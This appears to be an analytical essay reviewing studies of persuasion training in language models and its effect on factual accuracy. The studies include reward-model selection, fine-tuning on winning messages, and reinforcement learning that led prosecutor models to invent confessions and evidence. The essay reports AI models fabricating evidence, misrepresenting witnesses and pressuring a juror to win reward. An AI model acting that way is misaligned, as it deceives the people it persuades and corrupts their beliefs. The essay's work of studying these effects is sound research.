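Picking replies with the reward model lowered accuracy, but supervised fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues raised it by more than twice as much. The most plausible explanation for the gain is who wrote the dialogues, since the researchers did not choose them for accuracy.

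To choose the dialogues, Hackenburg and colleagues first discarded every conversation with a model that was less persuasive on average than a single 200-word message from GPT-4o. This removed six of the 13 models. Their claims were 40% to 71% accurate, while those of the other seven were 71% to 85% accurate. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 85%, and wrote about three quarters of the remaining conversations. Before they were modified, the Llama models in the second study were 71% and 77% accurate, so they were mostly imitating a more accurate model.

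This first step selected for persuasion and probably raised accuracy, because larger models tended to be both more persuasive and more accurate. Persuasiveness and accuracy thus had a positive covariance across models, but the reward model's results suggest that the covariance was slightly negative among replies from the same model. Within the same experiment, selecting for persuasion can therefore raise accuracy when choosing between models and lower it when choosing between one model's replies.

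In the second step, the researchers predicted each participant's final attitude from their initial attitude, the issue, and personal details such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final attitude most exceeded the prediction (10,302) and trained on 9,270 of them. This is a weak way to find persuasive dialogues. The standard errors in the second study imply that final attitudes typically differed from such predictions by about 15 points, while the average effects of the eligible models differed by only a few points. The top quarter must therefore have contained many ordinary conversations with people who happened to be easy to persuade.

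Fine-tuning may not have reliably increased persuasion because the model was trained to imitate only successful conversations. Without unsuccessful ones for comparison, this training also teaches a model to copy features that had no effect on the participant. The reward model was trained on equally noisy outcomes, but it learned patterns from tens of thousands of conversations, both successful and unsuccessful.

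Imitating a more accurate model does not guarantee accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model does not acquire GPT-4o's knowledge from copying its dialogues, and it could have learned to quote figures it did not know. But it could also have picked up GPT-4o's habits, such as preferring well-known facts to obscure ones. The fine-tuned models made slightly more claims than the unmodified ones and were still more accurate, so a higher claim density does not always lead to more errors.

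Part of the 4.89-point effect of fine-tuning may come from a difference in instructions. The models without fine-tuning each received one of the eight persuasion strategies, but the fine-tuned models received none. Some strategies affect accuracy, and the instruction to present facts and evidence lowered it in several models. The estimate for the reward model does not have this problem, because half the models with strategies used the reward model, as did half of those without.

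The study also had no control group of models fine-tuned on a random sample of dialogues from the same sources. If such models had gained as much accuracy, the gain would have come from who wrote the dialogues, and selecting them for persuasion would have had no effect. In any case, the result is not strong evidence against the Goodhart explanation, which predicts a loss of accuracy when training raises persuasion, because the training in this study did not raise it.

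### Smaller effects on commercial models

The researchers also applied the reward model to commercial models, which their developers had already post-trained. The second study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. The third used two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, and Grok-3 from xAI. The reward model increased persuasion by an average of 0.63 points over both studies, about a quarter of its effect on the Llama models. It had no detectable effect on accuracy.

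Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidates were too similar. Developers' post-training tends to make a model's answers more consistent, and using a reward model to choose among 20 nearly identical replies makes little difference. This fits the earlier approximation for best-of-k selection, where the effect shrinks as the candidates become less varied. Going from 12 candidates to 20 increases the expected effect by only about 15%, which would not make up for a large loss of variety.

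The results for individual models give little support to another possible explanation, that the reward model was less accurate on replies from models that were not in its training data. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o supplied more of the training conversations than any other model, yet in the third study the reward model increased its persuasive effect by only 0.27 points. GPT-4.5, which was not in the training data, gained 1.27 points, and the newer GPT-4o gained 0.98. These estimates are noisy, but if the explanation were right, the August 2024 version should have gained more than the other two.

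The results for the commercial models are too imprecise to show whether selecting for persuasion lowers accuracy when the original model is good. The Llama models lost about one point of accuracy for each point of persuasion they gained. At the same rate, the commercial models in the third study would have lost about 0.8 points, and the confidence interval includes both that loss and no loss. To distinguish the two, the researchers would have needed a larger sample or a method that increased persuasion more.

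### Why this is a weak test of optimization pressure

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the reward model's effect on persuasion as probably a lower bound, because it chose only among replies to the same prompt. The prompt included the persuasion strategy, which strongly affected what a model wrote. In the second study, models told to present facts and evidence made about nine claims per conversation, while those told to appeal to moral values made about two. The reward model could pick the most persuasive of 12 moral appeals, but it could not replace them with a list of facts. A reward model that chose among replies written under all eight strategies would have had more varied options, and its effect on accuracy might have been larger too.

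The generating model also didn't learn from the reward model's choices, whereas in reinforcement learning it would have. It stayed the same and generated 12 new candidates at every turn. Five rounds of best-of-12 selection add up to a KL divergence of about 8 nats over a conversation, but only a fifth of that applies to any one reply. If a model would invent a study in one reply out of 10,000, an invented study would appear among the 12 candidates about once in 800 turns.

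The reward model chose only among replies to the same prompt, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to conversations with or without it. Their result therefore comes close to measuring the covariance between accuracy and the reward model's score among such replies, which is the one that matters here.

That covariance appears to be small. If the accuracy of candidate replies has a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier illustration, a fall of 2.22 points under best-of-12 selection implies a correlation of only about −0.07 between accuracy and the reward model's score. The correlation between accuracy and real persuasiveness could be stronger or weaker, because the reward model predicts persuasiveness with error. This figure is also weak evidence about the effect of stronger selection.

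Testing the same model with 2, 12, 100 and 1,000 candidates would help show whether accuracy keeps falling, levels off or recovers as the number of candidates grows. Comparing the UK studies' results for 12 and 20 candidates cannot answer this, because only the third study used 20, and it used a different set of models.

### How far to trust the accuracy ratings

A fall of 2.22 points is small enough that modest measurement errors matter. The main concern is that the automated fact-checker may have treated the two groups of replies differently. Chance is less of a concern because the confidence interval is far from zero. The result also doesn't depend on counting claims as accurate when they score above 50, because the average score fell too, by 1.80 points out of 100.

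The evidence for the fact-checker is good but limited. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average of the two professionals' scores, while the professionals' scores correlated with each other at only 0.67, so some of the disagreement between the machine and the humans must come from the humans. But the researchers chose the 198 test messages so that their accuracy was spread evenly from 0 to 100. Most real messages are near the accurate end, and it is harder to tell a message that deserves 80 from one that deserves 70 than to tell 90 from 10. Agreement on ordinary messages is therefore probably lower.

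A correlation also does not show whether the fact-checker's errors are the same in every condition. If it wrongly marked true claims as inaccurate at the same rate in all replies, the difference between conditions would be about right. But suppose 75% of claims are true, and the fact-checker wrongly marks 10% of the true claims as inaccurate in ordinary replies and 13% in the replies the reward model chose. Measured accuracy would then fall by 2.25 points without any change in real accuracy.

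This could happen if the reward model tends to pick replies with more specific claims. A precise figure from an obscure report may be true but hard to find with a web search. The fact-checker had to score every claim from 0 to 100 and could not mark one as unverifiable, so some true claims may have received low scores for lack of evidence. The human fact-checkers did not review any replies that the reward model picked, so their ratings cannot show whether this happened.

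The measured loss of accuracy could also be too small, because the reward model and the fact-checker were both versions of GPT-4o. A false claim that sounds plausible to GPT-4o might receive both a high persuasion score and a high accuracy rating. The fact-checker's access to web search should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

The way the researchers averaged the ratings creates another difficulty. They calculated the share of accurate claims in each conversation and then averaged over conversations, so a conversation with one claim counted as much as one with 20. They left out conversations without checkable claims, which were about a quarter of those with the Llama models. Because the reward model increased the number of claims, it probably added some conversations to the average that would otherwise have had no checkable claims. If the claims in these conversations were less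 accurate than usual, the average would fall even if accuracy in the other conversations stayed the same.

Finally, the Llama results all depend on one reward model. A reward model trained on different conversations might have picked inaccurate replies more or less often. The confidence interval covers variation among participants and conversations, but not among reward models.

Taken at face value, the result suggests that the reward model did not penalize false claims enough to protect accuracy. It does not show whether false claims themselves raised scores or appeared alongside other features that did. The arm in which the researchers told a model to fabricate offers more direct evidence on that question. The most useful check on the size of the fall in accuracy would be to have human fact-checkers rate Llama replies without knowing whether the reward model had chosen them, and to let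 them mark claims as unverifiable.

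## Training models on audience reactions

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, unlike using a reward model to pick among its finished replies. The habits that won during training stay with the model and can carry over to topics and audiences that were not part of the training. El and Zou fine-tuned models on messages that won a vote, and found small and uneven losses of accuracy. Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward belief shift, and fabrications became several times as common.

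### Fine-tuning on winning messages

El and Zou trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which each have about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated all 20 members of the audience, using a short biography for each.

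Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model on the winner of each pair of messages, minimizes the average of

−log p(winning message | source),

where the source is the product description, biography or article. This loss falls as the model makes the winning messages more likely. Text feedback adds a second term of equal weight,

−Σ log p(comment | source, both messages),

which sums over the 20 comments from the audience.

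This is a mild form of selection. A model that fitted the first loss perfectly would write message y with probability 2 × p(y) × W(y), where p(y) is the original probability and W(y) is the chance that y beats another message from the original model. No kind of message could therefore become more than twice as common, even if it won every contest. If the audience always agreed on which message was better, the trained model's messages would beat the original's two times out of three. Real fine-tuning can depart from these limits, because a small model never fits its training examples perfectly and applies what it learns from one product to others.

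The table shows how far each model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, and the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other two tasks).

| Task and model | Win rate gain in points: rejection fine-tuning / text feedback | Flagged before training | Flagged after rejection fine-tuning | Flagged after text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
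| Sales, Qwen | +0.08 / +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +6.26 / +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +2.41 / +3.04 | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.16 / +4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +5.44 / +7.51 | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.82 / +2.43 | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

El and Zou mostly report these changes in relative terms, which makes them sound larger. They list the rise in Qwen's misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43% as "+57%", but it amounts to about five more pitches out of 1,024. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing in the paper's abstract is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or three more pitches in a thousand. The largest figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is more substantial, since the number of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 17 to 49.

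The "disinformation" label also differs from the word's usual meaning. GPT-4o flagged any number or quantitative claim that did not appear in the source, so the label would include a correct figure from elsewhere but not an invented quotation without numbers. The test for sales pitches was whether they recommended, justified or played down conduct that US law would probably treat as unfair or deceptive.

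### Rising misrepresentation and falling disinformation

Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading without becoming noticeably more persuasive, so this was not literally a trade of accuracy for persuasion. The Goodhart explanation assumes that training raises the measured quantity, but here training barely raised persuasiveness.

The result doesn't rule out direct selection, though. If choosing winners caused the whole rise from 0.91% to 1.43%, misleading pitches must have won about 79% of their contests. Because misleading pitches are so rare, even that large an advantage would add only about 0.15 percentage points to the overall win rate.

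Chance is a simpler explanation for a difference of five pitches, and a second experiment supports it. El and Zou repeated their training with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the country. Before training, Qwen's misrepresentation rate in sales was 1.17%. Rejection fine-tuning raised its win rate by 4.0 points and its misrepresentation rate to only 1.27%, while text feedback raised its win rate by 7.8 points and its misrepresentation rate to only 1.23%. If Qwen had to mislead customers to persuade them, the larger gain in persuasion should have come with the larger rise in misrepresentation.

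Llama's social media posts are a more direct problem for the simple version of the Goodhart explanation. Their disinformation rate fell by 14.7% with rejection fine-tuning and 28.9% with text feedback, while they won more contests. Disinformation rose in Qwen's posts, which the same audience judged. The reward left out truth for both models, as it did in every other task. As the covariance result predicts, leaving truth out doesn't determine whether accuracy rises or falls. If the audience simply liked invented figures, training should have made them more common in both models' posts.

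Each model's starting point may matter more. After text feedback, Qwen and Llama had similar rates of disinformation, at 4.8% and 5.5% of their posts. With the second audience, the rates were 4.8% and 5.7%. Perhaps the audience preferred a certain way of using figures, or both models picked it up from the comments they learned to predict. In either case, Qwen would have had to use more figures and Llama fewer to match it.

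But some of the fall in Llama's rate could also be chance. Untrained Llama's disinformation rate was 7.78% in the first experiment and 5.86% in the second, a gap nearly as large as the fall after training. Untrained Qwen's rates were 1.66% and 2.70%. The untrained models had not learned from either audience, so these differences should be random variation. The standard deviations in the paper don't reflect this variation well, because they come from running GPT-4o's check three times.

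Across both models, both audiences and all three tasks, GPT-4o flagged 3.9% of messages before training, 4.1% after rejection fine-tuning and 4.6% after text feedback. The average win rate rose by 4.2 points with rejection fine-tuning and by 5.2 with text feedback. Only the increase in flagged messages after text feedback is larger than chance would usually produce. El and Zou conclude that the strength of the effect depends on the audience and the kind of misbehavior. Populist language rose in every comparison, while election disinformation did not change on average with the second audience.

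Qwen's posts for the first audience show the clearest loss of accuracy. Their disinformation rate more than doubled with both methods, although selecting winning posts could at most have doubled the rate in the training examples. The excess may be chance, or fine-tuning may have spread a habit beyond the examples that taught it. Citing figures could be such a habit, since it may help a post win but also creates an opportunity for error. In one of the paper's cases, about a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta, the post gave no casualty figures before training. After rejection fine-tuning, it gave the article's figures of at least 78 dead and 180 injured. After text feedback, it gave the death toll as 80.

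### Do the gains depend on misleading people?

Misleading messages were too rare to account for most of the gain in persuasion. After training with text feedback, the win rate of Llama's sales pitches rose by 5.9 percentage points, while the share of misleading pitches rose by 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, those pitches would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. Under the same extreme assumption, misleading posts would explain about two fifths of the gain for Qwen's social media posts.

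El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on 40 people recruited through Prolific, keeping the 38 who passed attention checks. Each participant compared the trained and untrained models' pitches for 24 or 25 products and said which would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, which is very close to the result with simulated customers. The reported p-value of 0.00016 assumes that all 925 answers are independent, but they came from 38 people and 49 pairs of pitches, so the true uncertainty is larger.

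This shows that what the model learned from a simulated audience also worked on real people, at least in sales. But it isn't evidence that misrepresentation worked on them, because at a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading. The participants must mostly have responded to something else.

To check GPT-4o's judgments, El and Zou labeled 20 examples of each type of problem themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 for sales misrepresentation and on 18 of 20 for disinformation in each of the other tasks. This agreement shows that the flags are informative, but 20 examples are too few to show whether GPT-4o's error rate stayed the same after training. A change of half a percentage point in that rate could produce several of the differences in the table.

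El and Zou could have learned more about why accuracy fell by also training a model on the losing messages. If the audience's choices favored inaccurate messages, this model should have ended up more accurate than one trained on the winners. If fine-tuning itself caused the drop, both models should have become less accurate.

### Reinforcement learning on a juror's belief

Wei and colleagues applied much stronger pressure, in a game based on real criminal trials. Cheng, Shen and colleagues built the game in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), using records from 1674 to 1913 of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They divided each trial into pieces of evidence, such as a constable's statement that he found the missing clothes under a bed. Wei and colleagues used 1,121 of the trials for training and 100 for testing.

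Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B played the prosecutor. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, and its weights did not change. The juror also replied to each speech, which gave the prosecutor objections to answer. In symbols, the reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × r_f,

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability, μ₃ is the probability after the third speech, and r_f is a score for correct formatting.

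The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same case several times. Attempts that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Because μ₀ is the same for every attempt, subtracting it doesn't change what the model learns. The strength of the evidence also largely cancels out, because all the attempts concern the same trial. This leaves the covariance that matters for accuracy, which is the covariance, within a given case, between the number of fabrications in a speech and how far the speech moves the juror.

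After 100 steps of training, the prosecutors were far more persuasive. Against a stubborn juror, who initially put the probability of guilt at 0.1, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Both trained models brought this juror's probability to about 0.96 on average. Over the same period, the prosecutors' fabrications with this juror rose from about one per game to more than six.

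In one example, two men were on trial for stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first speech, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and noted that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In its second speech, the trained 4-billion-parameter model answered these doubts with fabricated evidence: a confession in one defendant's handwriting and a surveillance video from a public house, with times to the minute. The court records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

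In a case about forged bills, the 8-billion-parameter model cited three numbered pieces of evidence that were not on the list, including bank records and a recorded confession. The juror's probability was already 0.92 before this speech, so the model had little reward left to gain. By then, the model may have been inventing evidence habitually, not only when a case was difficult.

The format of the game also encourages making up facts. The instructions ask for about 500 words per speech, or 1,500 in total, while a piece of evidence averages about 33 words. A case with a dozen pieces of evidence therefore provides roughly 400 words of fact. A prosecutor can fill the rest with argument, but a juror who keeps asking for stronger proof will eventually ask for something that isn't in the list of evidence.

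### Neutral and stubborn jurors

Wei and colleagues also trained prosecutors against a neutral juror, who started at a probability of 0.5. At the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model fabricated evidence in 73% of games with the neutral juror and in nearly all games with the stubborn one.

This difference is evidence that the reward contributed to the fabrications. If reinforcement learning had only weakened the model's honesty training, the same number of steps should have weakened it about equally with either juror. But part of the difference may have arisen during the test, because a stubborn juror's objections could prompt any model to fabricate more. Testing both trained models against both jurors would separate the effect of training from the effect of the objections.

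Invented evidence may have worked so well because of the stubborn juror's instructions, which were to give little weight to vague or merely rhetorical arguments and to change its mind only for specific, well-supported proof. These instructions were meant to make the juror harder to persuade, but when real evidence is limited, they also increase the advantage of a prosecutor who invents specific proof.

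### What the juror could see

The juror could not check the evidence because its instructions contained the charge, the background of the case and a transcript of the speeches, but not the list of evidence. The juror was also told that the prosecutor might leave things out but that "the evidence they do reveal is always true". The prosecutor was instructed to be honest, but the reward did not enforce this.

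Economists often make a similar assumption in models of persuasion, that the sender can choose what to disclose but cannot lie. The assumption also held in Cheng and colleagues' main tests of simulated jurors, where a fixed procedure revealed real evidence from the trial. Wei and colleagues reused the instructions but let a language model write the speeches freely, so the assurance in them was no longer true.

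A juror who follows these instructions should treat an invented confession like a real one. The experiment therefore shows what happens when fabrication carries almost no penalty. The juror could still have doubted a claim that was absurd in itself, such as a surveillance video in a Victorian trial. But the trained prosecutors averaged more than six fabrications per game and still brought the juror close to certainty, so such doubts cannot have hurt them much.

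Fabrication was easy, but that doesn't explain why the model did it more often. It could have written three speeches about the real evidence without becoming less honest. The ease of fabrication alone therefore doesn't show whether the model was rewarded for the falsehood itself.

### Transfer to selling houses and giving advice

The trained prosecutors also fabricated more in conversations unrelated to trials. Wei and colleagues tested them on two tasks from Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, using up to five facts about it, such as whether it has a garage. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on having more energy, using up to five claims about diet and exercise. Neither model was trained on these tasks, but both fabricated substantially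 more after 100 steps of courtroom training than before. The 8-billion-parameter model's fabrications more than doubled.

Rewarding the models for persuading a juror thus also changed their behavior in settings where they were not rewarded. This is consistent with a trait spreading through shared weights. It also means that an audience's ability to catch fabrications would not necessarily protect it from a model that had learned to fabricate with a more trusting audience.

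The nutrition results are weaker evidence than the housing ones. They come from 28 games, all built from subsets of the same five claims. The check for fabrications uses only the list for each game, so it could count correct dietary advice as fabricated if the list doesn't include it. An unlisted claim that a house has a new kitchen is harder to defend, because the seller has no other source of information about the house.

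Training a model to complete a persuasive task does not always have this effect. Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the housing task with KTO, a method that learns from dialogues labeled as good or bad. They trained one version only for success at the task. They measured deception by how far the buyer's beliefs ended up from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score rose negligibly, from 0.42 before training to 0.44 after, but the success score fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Like supervised fine-tuning in the UK experiments, this training failed to improve what it targeted, so it is weak evidence about how much accuracy a model loses when persuasion training succeeds.

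### Comparing the two results

Fabrications became much more common in the courtroom, while El and Zou's models became only slightly less accurate. One likely reason is that the prosecutors were optimized more. They went through 100 rounds of selection, while El and Zou chose winners once, from pairs of messages.

The models also behaved differently before training. The prosecutors already made about one fabrication per game, so reinforcement learning had plenty of examples to reinforce. In El and Zou's tasks, GPT-4o flagged fewer than 8% of the original messages for misrepresentation or disinformation. A product description or news article gives a model enough material for a single paragraph, whereas the trial evidence had to supply material for three speeches. Any of these differences could matter as much as the strength of the training.

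Both studies used small models. Wei and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B, their largest model, with instructions that listed the permitted and forbidden strategies, and found a similar pattern. A more capable model might learn more honest ways of persuading a juror, or it might become better at inventing evidence.

### How reliable are the fabrication counts?

The model that played the juror also counted the fabrications. This is somewhat circular, but the model had the full list of evidence when it was counting. A claim counted only if it introduced a specific new fact, such as a named person, an object, a document, a date or a number. The model had to leave out unjustified conclusions and doubtful cases.

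But every invented fact counted as a separate fabrication under the rules, even when several were about the same witness or document. The video from the pub could count more than once because its description contained several invented details. Six fabrications per game might therefore mean two or three pieces of invented evidence. If training mainly taught the models to describe invented evidence in more detail, the fabrication count would rise faster than the number of pieces of invented evidence.

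Wei and colleagues had doctoral students review the model's verdicts on whether speeches in 30 games used each of 11 illegitimate strategies. The students agreed with 95% of the verdicts. However, the games came from untrained models and models that had been penalized for using those strategies, and none came from models trained on belief shift alone, which produced the largest counts. The students also checked only whether a strategy appeared, not the number of fabrications. The published examples leave little doubt that the trained models invented evidence, but the size of the increase is less certain.

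### Simulated jurors and real people

El and Zou's human test gives some reason to think that what works on a simulated audience also works on people. Nobody has run a similar test with the courtroom models, and there are reasons to expect real jurors to react differently.

Cheng and colleagues found that large language models update their beliefs roughly according to Bayes' rule, though they convict more often when the strongest evidence for the prosecution comes first. People are more varied, and some resist evidence against a conclusion they already favor. Cheng and colleagues also trained small models to argue for the prosecution. Models that faced several types of simulated juror in training moved beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than models that faced only Bayesian jurors.

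Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, criticize existing simulated listeners as unrealistically compliant or arbitrarily stubborn. They built listeners that become more resistant when the persuader repeats an argument or pushes too hard, and trained Qwen3-4B on the changes in these listeners' beliefs. Wei and colleagues' juror had no such rule, and their trained models often told it what to believe, in one case that the probability of guilt was at least 98%. Such demands became more common during training. A person who dislikes being pushed might shift their belief in the opposite direction and then examine the evidence more closely.

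## Whether false claims themselves are rewarded

Persuasion training made models fabricate routinely in the courtroom game, but training can make a behavior more common without directly rewarding it. Training directly selects for false claims only if they persuade better than the true claims the model could have made instead.

Training for persuasion can reward false claims even if the audience can't tell true figures from false ones, because a model can invent a figure that suits its argument better than the true one. A clean test would replace one true claim in a persuasive reply with an otherwise similar false one and measure whether the audience's beliefs shift more. So far, researchers have approximated this test by telling models to fabricate, telling models to be accurate, and comparing conversations that contain more and fewer false claims.

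### Telling a model to fabricate

In their second study, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to persuade people with facts and evidence. For about 1,840 participants, they also told it to use fabricated information. This instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.51 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 4.29), from roughly 75%. It did not make the model more persuasive. The estimated effect on attitudes was −0.73 points (95% confidence interval −1.74 to +0.28, p = 0.157).

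The result is only weak evidence against direct selection, because the instruction lowered accuracy by just 2.51 points. At about nine claims per conversation, that is one more false claim in every four or five conversations. Perhaps a model that already gets a quarter of its facts wrong doesn't invent many more false claims when told to.

A rough calculation suggests that the experiment was unlikely to detect even a large reward for false claims. Across the UK studies, each additional claim is associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If replacing a true claim with a false one added another 0.3 points, which would be a large reward, the instruction would have raised persuasion by only about 0.07 points. The experiment would have needed more than a million participants to have a good chance of detecting that effect. Taken at face value, the upper limit of +0.28 rules out only gains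 of more than about 1.2 points per false claim.

Even that limit may be too low. The analysis covers about 800 more people than this part of the study included. That matches the number of participants elsewhere in the study who talked to the same model with the same facts-and-evidence instruction. If those participants are the extra people, a reward model chose the replies for about half of them, which would have raised persuasion in the comparison group by roughly half a point. Correcting for this would move the estimate close to zero and the upper limit to about +0.8, or nearly 3 points per false claim.

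The experiment also measures the average effect of an instruction, while training reinforces whatever persuades best. Even if most of Llama's fabrications were no more persuasive than its real evidence, strong selection could still pick out the few that were. The result is therefore better evidence that careless fabrication doesn't help than that no fabrication does.

### Holding the number of claims fixed

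Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for an effect of false claims across all the conditions of their experiments, where a condition is a particular combination of model, instructions and training method. For each condition, they calculated the average attitude change, the average number of claims and the average number of inaccurate claims. They then fitted

attitude change = a + b × claims + c × inaccurate claims.

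Because the equation holds the total number of claims fixed, c estimates the effect of making one claim inaccurate instead of accurate. Under direct selection, c should be positive. Participants in the first study had two conversations, which the researchers analyzed separately.

| Conversations | b: one more accurate claim | c: one claim inaccurate instead of accurate |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 13 models | +1.21 | −3.45 (−4.05 to −2.86) |
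| First study, GPT-4o only | +0.43 | −0.20 (−4.07 to 3.66) |
| Second study | +0.49 | −0.35 (−0.89 to 0.18) |
| Third study | +0.31 | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08) |

All four estimates of c are negative, two of them significantly so. In the third study, b and c almost cancel, so each additional accurate claim is associated with 0.31 more points of persuasion and each additional inaccurate claim with almost no change. If these were causal effects, the audience would be penalizing inaccuracy, and persuasion training should make models more accurate.

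These estimates probably aren't causal effects, because the researchers didn't randomize accuracy. The 13 models in the first row include one with only half a billion parameters, whose claims were 40% accurate. Small models like this are bad at persuading for many reasons, but the equation attributes much of their weakness to their errors. It implies that one false claim cancels the benefit of nearly two true ones, which is hard to believe.

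Differences between models may also explain the third study's result. When told to present facts, Grok-3 made about 35 claims per conversation, of which 45% were accurate, and moved attitudes by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 made about 22 claims, of which 72% were accurate, and moved attitudes by 15.5 points. Grok's errors might have put people off, but it's also possible that Grok was a worse persuader for other reasons, or that people stopped absorbing claims long before the 35th. In the equation, every claim adds the same amount. If later claims actually add less, and the conditions with the most claims also have the most errors, c will be negative even if errors don't reduce persuasion.

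Both problems push c downwards, so they could hide a real reward for falsehood. The second row avoids comparisons between models, but it uses only 16 conditions, and its interval includes almost any plausible effect in either direction. The regression therefore neither supports direct selection nor rules it out. It would be more relevant to compare individual conversations about the same issue, with the same model and instructions, because training selects among such conversations.

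### What moved the simulated juror

The main evidence for direct selection comes from the courtroom game. Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games in which two small models tried to persuade the stubborn juror. The prosecutor had ordinary instructions in some games, a list of permitted and forbidden strategies in others, and orders to use just one of 42 strategies in the rest. Another model recorded which of the 42 strategies appeared in each game.

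The simplest analysis would correlate the use of a strategy with the juror's final probability of conviction. But some trials have stronger evidence, and some instructions produce better speeches, whatever the strategy. The researchers therefore calculated an adjusted correlation for each strategy k:

rₖ = Corr(x̃ₖ, ỹ), where ỹᵢ = yᵢ − α(cᵢ) − β(gᵢ).

Here yᵢ is the juror's final probability in game i, α(cᵢ) is the typical effect of that game's prompt and model, and β(gᵢ) is the typical effect of its trial. xₖ is 1 if the strategy appears in a game and 0 if it doesn't, and x̃ₖ is xₖ after a corresponding adjustment. rₖ measures whether the juror ended up more convinced than usual for that trial, prompt and model when a prosecutor used the strategy more than usual. The juror always started at 0.1, so a higher final probability means a larger belief shift.

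False information, misrepresentation and belief coercion (telling the juror what to conclude) were among the strategies with the highest adjusted correlations. They were also the ones that became much more common during reinforcement learning. Direct selection predicts this, and the evidence comes from the right comparison, between different attempts at the same trial.

However, the adjustment doesn't control for how many claims a speech contained or how specific they were. A speech counted as false information only if it invented a specific, checkable fact, so every speech in that group was specific, while the other group mixed specific speeches with vague ones. The juror's instructions were to discount vague arguments and believe any evidence the prosecutor revealed. A preference for specific claims could produce the whole correlation, even if true and false claims were equally persuasive.

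Misrepresentation is harder to explain this way. In the example the researchers gave the model doing the recording, a witness saw a man of similar build near a shop, but the speech claims that the witness positively identified the defendant inside it. This comes close to the ideal test, because a stronger false claim replaces a weaker true one and the number of claims stays the same. The high correlation for misrepresentation is therefore better evidence for direct selection than the correlation for invented facts. But speeches that exaggerate the evidence may also be more forceful in general, and that force could have persuaded the juror. The high correlation for belief coercion, which adds no evidence, makes this more plausible.

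Two legitimate strategies, logical appeal and anchoring (using an early piece of information as a reference point), also had positive correlations. So the juror didn't respond only to falsehood, and a model could in principle have earned more reward by reasoning better. But it may have had less room to improve that way. If most speeches already contain a logical argument, there are few left to add one to, whereas a model that fabricates about once per game can easily fabricate more.

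The correlation could also understate the effect of fabrication. A doubtful juror asks for more proof, and a prosecutor may respond by inventing some. Fabrications would then be more common in games that were already going badly for the prosecutor, which would lower their correlation with success.

Wei and colleagues' data could support a stronger test. One of the 42 single-strategy prompts told the prosecutor to use only false information, and another to use only empirical evidence. Comparing the juror's average belief under these two prompts would be a real experiment, because the researchers chose the instructions. The adjusted correlations may leave this information out, since subtracting each prompt's average also removes the differences between prompts.

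### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

The largest change in accuracy comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to models that argued for or against such theories. An earlier version, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, appeared in January 2026 with three experiments. The July revision added a fourth, with newer models.

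Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A model then argued either that the theory was true or that it was false, and the participant rated their belief again. About 91% of the theories were false according to the researchers' automated fact-checker, which had access to the web. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then had a corrective conversation. In the first two experiments, this left their average belief lower than at the start.

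In the first two experiments, the model had permission to invent evidence. The first used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the standard version had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table gives the average change in belief and the share of the model's supporting claims that the fact-checker rated below 40 out of 100, which the researchers counted as false.

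| Model and instructions | Promoting: change in belief | Promoting: false claims | Debunking: change in belief | Debunking: false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to invent | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to invent | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

When the model could invent evidence, it promoted the theories about as effectively as it debunked them, but it made many more false claims when promoting them. Instructing it to be accurate made it roughly two thirds less effective at promoting the theories, while its debunking stayed about as effective as before. This looks like strong evidence that much of its success in promoting the theories depended on false claims.

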